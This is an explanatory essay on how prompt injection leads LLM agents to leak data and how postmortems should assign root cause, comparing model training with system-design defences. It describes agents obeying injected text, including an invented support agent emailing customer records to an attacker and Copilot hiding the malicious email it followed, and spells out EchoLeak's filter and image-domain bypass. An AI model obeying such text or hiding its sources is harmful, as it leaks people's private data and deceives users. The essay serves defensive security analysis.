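# Root cause analysis of prompt injection and data exfiltration incidents in LLM agents

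## How injected text becomes a data leak, and what a postmortem is for

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it call tools such as search, email or a command line. A chatbot only produces text for somebody to read, but an agent can also request actions. The model writes the name of a tool and the details to pass to it, and ordinary program code, called the scaffolding, carries out the request. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), scaffolding may combine the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls into one template, turn the model's output into properly formed calls, and check whether a tool is safe to use. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output, and it grows as the agent works. If the agent opens a web page, the page's text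 joins the context, and the next output depends on that text too.

In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types text meant to make the model break its developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in content that the agent will read while doing someone else's task, such as a web page, an email or a file. Greshake and colleagues named the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one test, on a mock search engine running on GPT-4, they put an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article.

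Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they read instructions and data as one stream, as Andrews explains in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (2026), a study for the security vendor Signals Corps. Nothing in the stream marks which text the model should obey. Developers can label outside content and train models to give it less authority, but this training sometimes fails. Gavish, of Google's generative AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that this is not a problem one "solves" and moves on from.

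An injected instruction leads to exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it, only if the agent obeys the instruction, can access private data, and has an outbound channel. An outbound channel is any route by which the agent's output can reach an outsider, such as an email or a web address the agent fetches.

### An invented case

In this invented example, an online furniture shop runs a support agent with three tools. The first reads tickets, which anyone can submit through a form on the shop's website. The second looks up customer records, which include names, addresses and order histories. The third sends email from the shop's support address. The developer has instructed the agent to answer each ticket, look up whatever it needs and pass refunds to a human.

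A ticket arrives that begins as an ordinary complaint about a late delivery. A later paragraph instructs whoever handles the ticket to collect the records of other recent customers and email them to an outside address, and it includes a plausible business reason. A filter compares the ticket with a list of known attack phrases and finds no match. The text is now stored in a database, but no data has leaked yet.

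An hour later, a scheduler starts the agent on the morning's tickets. The scaffolding calls the ticket-reading tool and copies the result, which includes both the complaint and the injected instruction, into the context below the developer's instructions. The model then outputs a call to look up forty customer records. The scaffolding allows the call because it is well formed and the agent's account has permission to read customer records, which its job requires. The context now contains both private data and an outsider's instruction, and the agent has a tool that can send email to any address. The model writes an email with the records in its body. The mail server delivers it, and the agent then writes an apology about the sofa and closes the ticket.

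Eleven days later, a customer complains that a scammer called her and knew exactly what she had ordered, and the shop begins to investigate.

The shop could have stopped this chain of events at several points. A different model might have flagged the odd paragraph instead of following it. The lookup tool could have returned only the record of the person who opened the ticket, and the email tool could have sent messages only to that person's address. The shop could also have required staff approval for each outgoing message. All of these controls were missing or failed, and the investigators will have to debate which of these gaps to call the cause.

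### What a postmortem is for

Software companies try to settle such arguments in a document called a postmortem. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what people did to contain it, its root cause or causes, and the follow-up work meant to prevent a recurrence. The purpose of a postmortem is to produce that follow-up work. Google's engineers write one after any data loss, among other triggers. Senior colleagues then review the draft, and one of their questions is whether the root cause was "sufficiently deep". For the furniture shop, "the agent emailed the records" would be true but far too shallow, because it doesn't show anyone what to change.

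A root cause is the condition that a postmortem names as the one to correct. People dispute whether an incident has only one, and Google hedges by writing "root cause(s)". A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident possible or more likely but was not sufficient to cause it.

Aviation defines the second idea carefully. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, which the pilots' federation IFALPA quotes in *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), covers any action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less probable or its consequences milder. The same rules define causes as whatever "led to" the accident, and naming them does not assign fault or liability. Under the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Investigation report terminology*, investigators test first whether the factor existed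 and then whether it had influence. Both tests require a degree of proof between the courts' "balance of probabilities" and "beyond reasonable doubt".

The shop's email tool easily passes the test. Its configuration shows that it accepted any recipient, and if it had accepted only the complainant, the forty records would probably not have leaked. An attacker who opened the ticket under the outside address would have defeated that restriction, which is a reason to look for more than one factor. The test is harder to apply to the model's conduct, because investigators would need to know what a different model, or the same model on another occasion, would have done with the same ticket.

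Postmortems in this tradition are also blameless. Reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Google traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill, and argues that people who fear punishment keep problems to themselves. The engineer who let the shop's email tool write to any address did so because customers write from all sorts of addresses. Blameless reviewers would ask why nobody noticed the risk of combining that permission with the customer records and a public web form.

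The blameless approach does not extend to the attacker, and it fits the model awkwardly. Google's chapter rests on the idea that one cannot "fix" people but can fix the systems around them. In the shop, the model made the bad decision in a role that a clerk once filled, but the model is itself part of the system, and its developer can retrain or replace it. If Gavish is right, no retraining will solve the problem permanently, even though the option to change the model makes it tempting to name it as the root cause.

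### Three assumptions that stop holding

Engineers usually start investigating a software failure by reproducing it, but this often does not work with an agent. Language models commonly choose each piece of output at random from weighted possibilities, so the same context can produce a leak in one run and a harmless apology in the next. If the shop's ticket causes a leak in one run out of ten on average, an engineer who submits it ten more times will see no leaks about 35% of the time, and may well conclude that the ticket was not to blame.

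Small differences in the surrounding text also matter. Andrews tested three Claude models on web responses with instructions planted in their headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers do not display. By default, the models noticed the instructions and did not act on them. When the user's request included an order to follow the site's directions, the models followed the planted instructions in 7 of 9 runs. The sample is tiny, but an investigator who restored the page and reworded the request could evidently get the opposite result. The page may also differ between the agent's visit and the investigator's. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified its visitor as an AI bot, and a server that can make this distinction can send an agent text that it withholds from a human investigator.

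Data can leak even when every component meets its specification. In the furniture shop, the form stored what the customer typed, the lookup tool returned the right records to an authorised account, and the mail server delivered a valid message. There can also be a defect. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a security scanner in the scaffolding that misses some injections. Engineers ordinarily expect to find a fault in the code, but an investigation that accepts no other answer may find nothing, or only a trivial bug that happened to be nearby.

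Defenders also can't expect hostile input to look hostile. Many older attacks on software contain strange characters or malformed requests that a filter can catch, but an injection is made of ordinary language, and the same sentence can be an attack on one page and a quotation in a security tutorial on another. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched web pages for 3,963 tell-tale phrases, and fewer than half of the 31,206 matches turned out to be instructions aimed at a machine. The search could only find wordings that resembled known ones, so it would have missed the paragraph in the shop's ticket, which gave a plausible business reason.

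The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a December 2026 incident in which all three expectations failed. A developer was using the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider, when routine queries began returning a long block of English text addressed to the AI agent running them. The text contained instructions to send back the computer's login name and public IP address, along with the agent's own task and operating instructions, none of which was relevant to the queries. The connection had a valid certificate for the provider's own domain, and the company acknowledged that it had sent the text on purpose, as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse.

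The hostile input came from a supplier the user had every reason to trust, and Alibaba Cloud says the code that produced it was working as intended. The text appeared only for requests that carried the tool's exact identifying string, and another forum user could not reproduce it. The company attributed the text to a high rate of requests, but the developer also received it after a single request, and nobody has publicly explained the discrepancy. The company has promised to stop returning such prompts.

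### Incidents, hazards and injections in the wild

Nothing public shows that any agent sent Alibaba Cloud the data, and the company has not said whether it received any. On that evidence, the episode is an AI hazard rather than an AI incident, a distinction that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, draws in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the harms that count: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal obligations that protect basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. The furniture shop had an incident because the mail server accepted the message.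 If the server had rejected it, the same ticket, model and permissions would have resulted in a hazard.

Many of the best-documented cases of data theft by prompt injection are hazards in this sense, because they are demonstrations by researchers with no known victims. In EchoLeak, the most familiar example, a security team used an email to extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ezell and colleagues intend their method of analysis for hazards as well as incidents, which seems right, since a demonstration exposes the same missing controls as a theft. But a researcher knows exactly which text caused the leak, can try as often as necessary, and publishes the attempt that succeeded. A company investigating a real leak has only one run, already over, and may not know which of a hundred documents to suspect. Demonstrations show that an attack is possible but provide very little evidence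 of how often attackers use it.

The available counts of prompt injections come from the public web. For *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google's threat intelligence teams searched several versions of Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. They looked for known injection phrases, had the Gemini model sort the matches by apparent intent, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to win favourable mentions from AI assistants, and notices meant to keep AI agents away. Only a small number of injections aimed to steal data, and the example Google showed was a site owner's experiment. Detections of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, so the rise may be from a very low base.

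Khodayari and colleagues examined about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, or 1.2 billion addresses, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. These pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample, roughly one in 87,000. Two further data sources brought the total to 15,387 injections, 95% of which came from 54 recurring templates. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. Site operators had planted four-fifths of the Common Crawl injections on their own pages. Another 220, or 1.8%, came from user comments and posts, the closest equivalent on the open web to a support ticket from a stranger.

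They also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied up to 8% of the time, but compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. These rates measure how often models followed the injected instructions, not how often data leaked, because a model summarising a page has no customer records to leak.

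In the most recent count, which is narrower, Andrews read the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl and found injection attempts on 30 sites. The attempts on 22 of those sites were pranks. The few aimed at real actions could work only on an agent able to take those actions, such as one with access to a database.

These low figures suggest that in 2026 most people who wrote instructions on the open web for any AI agent that visited were joking, advertising or protecting their own pages. The figures are a poor guide to the furniture shop's risk, because each scan looked for recognisable wording in an archive of public pages. Google notes that its scan omits most social media. No such archive contains support tickets, private inboxes or shared company documents, where an outsider can target a particular agent whose tools are useful to an attacker.

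## The view that the model is the root cause

In every successful attack, a model follows instructions in text that it should only have read. In the furniture shop case, several components handled the hostile paragraph, but only the model followed its instructions. Some model developers and security researchers therefore attribute every such incident to the same weakness in the model.

### No boundary between instructions and data

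*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older weakness. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In a SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a form field, the website's code pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

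A language model reads a single stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and only predicts the next token. David C writes that models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data".

Others go further and call the model's behavior the cause. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls models' uniform treatment of text from different sources "the structural cause" of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) groups prompt injection with requests for forbidden content and attempts to extract private information, and traces all three to "the same root cause: the model may follow the wrong instruction".

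This view is more persuasive than it may sound. Shops have long given clerks customer records, a way to write to people, and letters from strangers. This isn't dangerous if the clerk can tell a complaint from an instruction to follow. Suppose a shop gives the same job to an LLM agent that can't tell the difference. If the shop restricts the email tool but keeps the model, the agent will still follow strangers' instructions, and the next attacker may find another way to exploit it.

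### Training models to rank their sources

If the root cause is that models obey the wrong text, the obvious fix is to train them not to. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. It described models at the time as executing every instruction as if "in kernel mode", the state in which an operating system lets code do anything. OpenAI currently ranks system messages from the model's provider first, then developer messages, then user messages, and the results of tool calls last.

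*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, states the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th source would accept, counting down from the most trusted. At each step, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. A source may narrow the choice only if it would accept at least one of the responses left by the more trusted sources. Otherwise the model ignores its demand.

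The furniture shop developer's instructions don't forbid emailing other customers' records, so some responses satisfy both the developer and the attacker, and the formula, applied literally, lets the injected instruction through. OpenAI clearly doesn't intend this, since it tells models in its post to ignore malicious instructions in tool output. But then the model has to judge which instructions are malicious. It can't ignore them all because, as the software developer Willison (2024) noted when the original paper appeared, some instructions in untrusted text are harmless and refusing them may serve the user worse. For example, a customer might ask for a reply in French.

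Guo and colleagues built training exercises that paired a high-priority instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, with a short program that checked whether the response complied. A second model, without safety training, wrote a lower-priority message meant to provoke a violation, tested it on the model being trained, and revised it based on the result, up to a fixed number of tries. The model being trained then received a reward for each response that passed the check. Some exercises contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, because otherwise a model could score well by refusing everything.

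Although the exercises were simple, training on them also helped agents resist prompt injection. The trained version of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, resisted every attack in the company's internal collection of prompt injections, while the original had resisted 44%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, resistance rose only from 88% to 91%. Training also modestly lowered the model's score for matching users' preferences, from 0.46 to 0.40.

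Developers can feed incidents into the same process. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for Atlas, a browser with an agent that reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent and let it try each attack in a simulator, which returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. One successful attack used an email to make the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent against the new attacks and released the updated model to all Atlas users. The company says it can also use techniques from real attacks in this process.

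An investigator at the furniture shop who held this view might write:

> The root cause is that the model does not reliably separate instructions from data, so it followed an instruction in a customer's ticket. As corrective action, we will send the ticket to the model's developer for use in training, add it to our own tests, and switch to the model with the lowest measured rate of successful injection.

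### How often attacks succeed

The last of those actions depends on published rates, and developers publish them unevenly. Many of the figures come from the system cards that Anthropic issues with new Claude models. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no equivalent to an outside test showing how the model's defences weakened over a long conversation.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results for a Claude model released in July 2026, including a test by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's earlier article, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, gives Gray Swan's figures for a late-2025 model. Digital Applied (2026), an agency, took the coding figures from Anthropic's June 2026 card. The table also includes results from Guo and colleagues, who paid 127 people to make OpenAI's models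 break higher-priority instructions.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
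| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5-Mini | Human attackers | about 33 per task | 36.2% of tasks | Guo and colleagues |
| GPT-5-Mini, trained | Human attackers | about 52 per task | 11.7% of tasks | Guo and colleagues |
| GPT-5-Mini, trained, with monitor | Human attackers | about 43 per task | 7.1% of tasks | Guo and colleagues |

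Later Claude models seem to have kept or extended these gains. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1, from early September 2026, its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, shows the model doing as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported, but warns that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

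Only rows that share a test are comparable, and the number of attempts matters. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time, and a hundred would do so more than 99% of the time. The measured rate after a hundred attempts was 63%. Some targets probably fail quickly while others resist almost every attack, in which case an average is a poor guide to the risk for one shop's agent. Anyone can submit a hundred tickets through a public form, so the single-attempt rate would understate the shop's risk. On the other hand, the human attackers in the OpenAI study could refine their attempts, and a stranger filling in a web form learns much less from each failure.

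The zero for Opus 5 is impressive, but it should be interpreted with similar care. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty. Real attackers also look for whatever the test left out. The trained GPT-5-Mini had a perfect score on OpenAI's fixed collection of injections, yet people who could adapt their attacks succeeded against it on more than a tenth of their tasks. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack it, the attacker's success rate started low and rose during training.

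### A weakness that every deployment shares

The main problem with this view is that the investigator's stated root cause would fit almost any injection incident. Every deployment of a current language model lacks this boundary, including the great majority that have not leaked anything. Its absence therefore cannot explain why this shop lost forty records when another shop, running the same model with tighter limits on what the agent could access, would not have.

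A root cause is also supposed to be something that people can correct, but the sources that best support this view give reason to doubt that the model can be. Wallace and colleagues called the lack of a hierarchy only "one of the underlying causes", and they were encouraged by how programmers had solved SQL injection. David C thinks that comparison is dangerous. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that outsiders can always hope to trick into using its privileges for them. He accepts that training can reduce the risk, but he puts more weight on limits that ordinary code enforces. OpenAI, which has a commercial incentive to be optimistic, says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

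Filters don't make this view more defensible. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Shadwell and Spânu write that filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that read like routine office correspondence and worked in half of the tests.

In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI revealed that xAI's chatbot Grok would decrypt and follow encrypted instructions in web content, and that it leaked users' names, locations and chat histories as a result (OECD, *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack*, 2026). Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that the attack still worked on the day of publication, although xAI had known about it since June. Whatever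 training and filtering xAI had in place did not stop it. A business that depended on Grok and had named the model as its root cause would have spent those two months waiting for xAI to fix it.

*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that even a model trained on the hierarchy depends on the scaffolding to label text correctly, because the model gives more weight to any text that carries a privileged label. If the shop's scaffolding had pasted each ticket into a message marked as coming from the user, the model would have treated the attacker as its user, as its training required, and the error would have been in the scaffolding. Investigators should therefore check how the ticket was labelled before they blame the model for obeying it.

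Defenders of the view can reply that a weakness shared by all models is worse in some than in others. On the same Gray Swan test, with the same 15 attempts, attacks succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. Training cut the human attackers' success against GPT-5-Mini to a third, even though they tried harder. OpenAI also says that most known attempts to steal data from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses. OpenAI is less likely to know about attempts that succeeded quietly, but the test results support the same conclusion.

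This reply shows that the choice of model was a contributing factor in the aviation sense, since a more resistant model would have made the leak less probable. It doesn't show that the model was the root cause, because nobody can tell from a published rate how a different model would have handled this ticket. The reply does improve the investigator's draft, though. If the shop had kept an older model to save money when a more resistant one was available, the postmortem could name that decision, which the shop made and can reverse.

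## The view that the system's design is the root cause

The furniture shop can choose a more resistant model, but no available model is certain to ignore every stranger's instructions. Some security researchers therefore assume the model will sometimes follow them, and ask why that was enough to cause a leak. In the shop, one agent could read tickets from anybody, look up any customer and write to any address. On this view, that combination is the root cause, because the developer chose it and should have expected the model to fail at some point.

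### Three abilities in one agent

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gave the usual name, "lethal trifecta", to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. He advises people who connect their own tools to an agent never to combine all three.

It's easy to accidentally combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An email tool provides the first two, because strangers can write to the inbox. Data can leave in any web address that a tool requests or in a link that the user clicks. Willison's example of a single tool that combines all three is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site. It could read private code, read public issues, which anyone can file, and publish proposed changes. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because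 in web security that is "very much a failing grade".

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

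Property C is broader than Willison's outbound channel because it also covers actions such as making a payment. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta wants a person to supervise the agent, or another reliable check on what it does.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, and the furniture shop has the same options. The shop could accept tickets only from trusted senders, but that would make the public form useless. It could remove the agent's access to customer records, but then the agent couldn't tell customers where their orders are. Or it could let the agent email only trusted recipients on its own and have staff check drafts to everyone else, which would keep the support desk working.

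### How information-flow control stops a leak

The Rule of Two restricts a whole session, so it also rules out many harmless actions. Information-flow control is more selective because software labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind.

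FIDES uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If a text is derived from two documents, only people who may read both documents may read it.

Two policies use these labels. The integrity policy allows a consequential tool call only if trusted data alone led to it. The confidentiality policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

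In the furniture shop, only the staff and the customer described in a record would be allowed to read it. Only the staff could read all forty records, so only they could receive an email containing them all. The software would block the attacker's email without having to check whether the ticket looked suspicious.

However, the integrity policy blocks too much when applied to an ordinary agent. Once a ticket is in the context, the software must treat every later tool call as untrusted, so it would also block the apology about the sofa.

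Willison proposed a way around this in 2023, using two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on this idea, as Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains. In the furniture shop, a system like CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

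1. The privileged model reads the developer's instructions and writes a short program that fetches the ticket, finds the order number, looks up the order, drafts a reply and sends it.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It stores the ticket as untrusted data and doesn't show the text to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and returns an order number. The injected paragraph may mislead this model, but the model can't call a tool or add a step to the program.
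4. The interpreter tracks which data each result came from and who may read it.
5. Before the program sends the email, the interpreter checks the recipient against the shop's policy. The address on the customer's order passes. An address from the ticket that matches no permitted reader fails, and the interpreter blocks the message or asks a member of staff.

The tracking in step 4 fixes a flaw in the two-model design. Without it, an injection could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the customer's, and the privileged model would use it without detecting the substitution.

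FIDES is closer to an ordinary agent. It hides a tool result from the planning model only when showing it would make the context less trusted or more confidential. Neither system guarantees a good answer. For example, an injection could still make the quarantined model write an empty summary.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table gives the number of successful injections, after they removed cases the benchmark had misclassified, and the share of tasks completed without an attack.

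| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50% | 65% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With policies on for both, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, averaged over the four settings. But it completed about 50% of tasks, while an ordinary agent with no protection completed about 84%. The result of zero successful attacks also depends partly on how the data was labelled. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a real company doesn't have a list of the fields attackers will use.

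Reports disagree on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks while "maintaining comparable task performance". *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that in an adapted run of CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that enabling CaMeL's policy checks halved its performance on the banking tasks. Both less favourable results come from developers of rival systems, but they fit the pattern Costa and colleagues found in their own system.

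The tracking software can also have bugs. Garby and colleagues showed that CaMeL labelled a variable as secret only if the program changed it, although leaving it unchanged could also reveal the secret. Their own agent runs on an interpreter with machine-checked security proofs, and attacks on it succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

A more recent design loses less. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow control to the command line, where nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. It tracks which files and network sources a command reads, holds back its file changes, and checks each network request before it leaves. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that required approval for every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe, but it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks.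 In separate tests without human approval, none of the attacks succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, privately reported to Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal this data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the team's account.

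The attack began with an email, which could come from any outside address. Microsoft had a classifier to keep injected instructions away from the model, but the team worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.

Copilot searches the mailbox for material relevant to each question. The team couldn't see how the search worked, so they wrote a long email covering many everyday workplace topics. When an employee later asked about one of those topics, Copilot put part of the email into the context alongside internal data. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out the most sensitive information it could find, and wrote it into a web address on the attacker's server.

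The attack still had to send that address outside the company. Microsoft's software removed external links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in an alternative way. The employee still had to click the link, so the team used the same gap to put an image in the answer. Browsers fetch images automatically.

The attack also had to get past the Copilot page's content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams domain was, and it had a service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser contacted the Teams service, which contacted the attacker's server, and the stolen data arrived as part of the requested address. The email had also included an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source.

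Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), and published its advisory on June 11. The advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft wrote that it had fully mitigated the vulnerability, that customers didn't need to do anything, and that nobody had exploited it. The advisory doesn't describe the fix. Reddy and Gujral mention reported changes that strip some links and images from outside content and let customers keep external messages out of certain answers.

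An investigator can ask of each control whether repairing it alone would have stopped the leak:

| Control | What went wrong | Would repairing it alone have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | The email read like a request to a person | Yes for this email, but perhaps not for a reworded one |
| Separation of outside email from internal data | Copilot put both in one context | Yes |
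| Removal of links and images | The filter missed an alternative format | Yes, because the link and the image both relied on this gap |
| List of approved image domains | A Teams service passed requests to outside servers | No, because an employee could still have clicked the link |
| Citation of sources | The model obeyed the instruction to omit the email | No, although the employee might have become suspicious |

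Three repairs would each have stopped the attack that Aim Labs demonstrated, so asking what would have stopped it doesn't identify a single root cause. But the repairs would not work equally well against the next attack. A classifier has to recognise hostile wording, and a link filter has to recognise every link format, several of which Aim Labs found that Microsoft's filter missed. Keeping outside email away from internal data works whatever the email contains. Ravia likewise considers the core of the attack to be an "LLM scope violation", in which an outsider's text directs the model to data that the outsider has no right to see.

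Reddy and Gujral, who ran no experiments, argue that EchoLeak fails if Copilot never uses email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This contradicts their table of defences, which marks using only internal sources by default as failing to stop the automatic leak. The argument seems right for a strict rule, since the model can't obey an email it never receives, but a default that users can override could still let such an email through.

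Information-flow control would not automatically have caught EchoLeak either. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default and check policies just before tool calls, but in EchoLeak the data left through the reply. Their framework can check replies too, but the developer has to realise that displaying an answer may send data somewhere.

### The postmortem this view would produce

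For the furniture shop, the entry would read something like this:

> The root cause is that one agent could read tickets from the public, look up any customer and email any address without approval. To correct this, we will limit each lookup to the order named in the ticket, send replies only to the address on that order, and have staff approve any exception.

Recording the system's design as the root cause, rather than the model, identifies something specific to the shop, and the shop can make every change itself. If replies went to the customer who placed the order, an attacker who opened a ticket under their own address would gain nothing by naming someone else's order.

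### Products that need all three abilities

The diagnosis is harder to apply to Copilot. Someone who asks how a client's latest email affects an internal budget needs an assistant that reads both. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose secure designs, by its own account, prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed involved reading a file and following the instructions in it. The policies were right to block these tasks, but a customer might have bought the agent to do them. If people pay for the combination, naming it as the root cause may leave the company with no correction it is willing to make.

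Microsoft's response to EchoLeak also counts against this view. The company fixed the vulnerability within months and announced no redesign. The official record Microsoft filed, which appears in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, classes the flaw as a failure to neutralise special elements in output before another component uses it. That describes a filtering mistake, which Microsoft could fix without changing what Copilot may read.

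Defenders of this view can reply that closing an outbound channel is one of the corrections they recommend. Willison says that vendors have fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually in this way. But closing one channel doesn't remove the system's ability to communicate externally, and an attacker may find another. Microsoft has since disclosed more information leaks in Copilot, including *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-42824*, the second of which it classes as command injection. One would expect repeated leaks if the design were at fault, but Microsoft's descriptions are too general to show that the later flaws resemble EchoLeak.

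When a product needs all three abilities, both Meta and CaMeL fall back on human approval. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of permission requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless, but their declining attention is a weakness. Flowsh would help if people read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, but counting requests can't show whether they do.

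Someone also has to decide which sources to trust. Many developers would have labelled Alibaba Cloud's own service as trusted, and the integrity policy would then have let the agent act on the service's instructions. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to write and maintain such policies.

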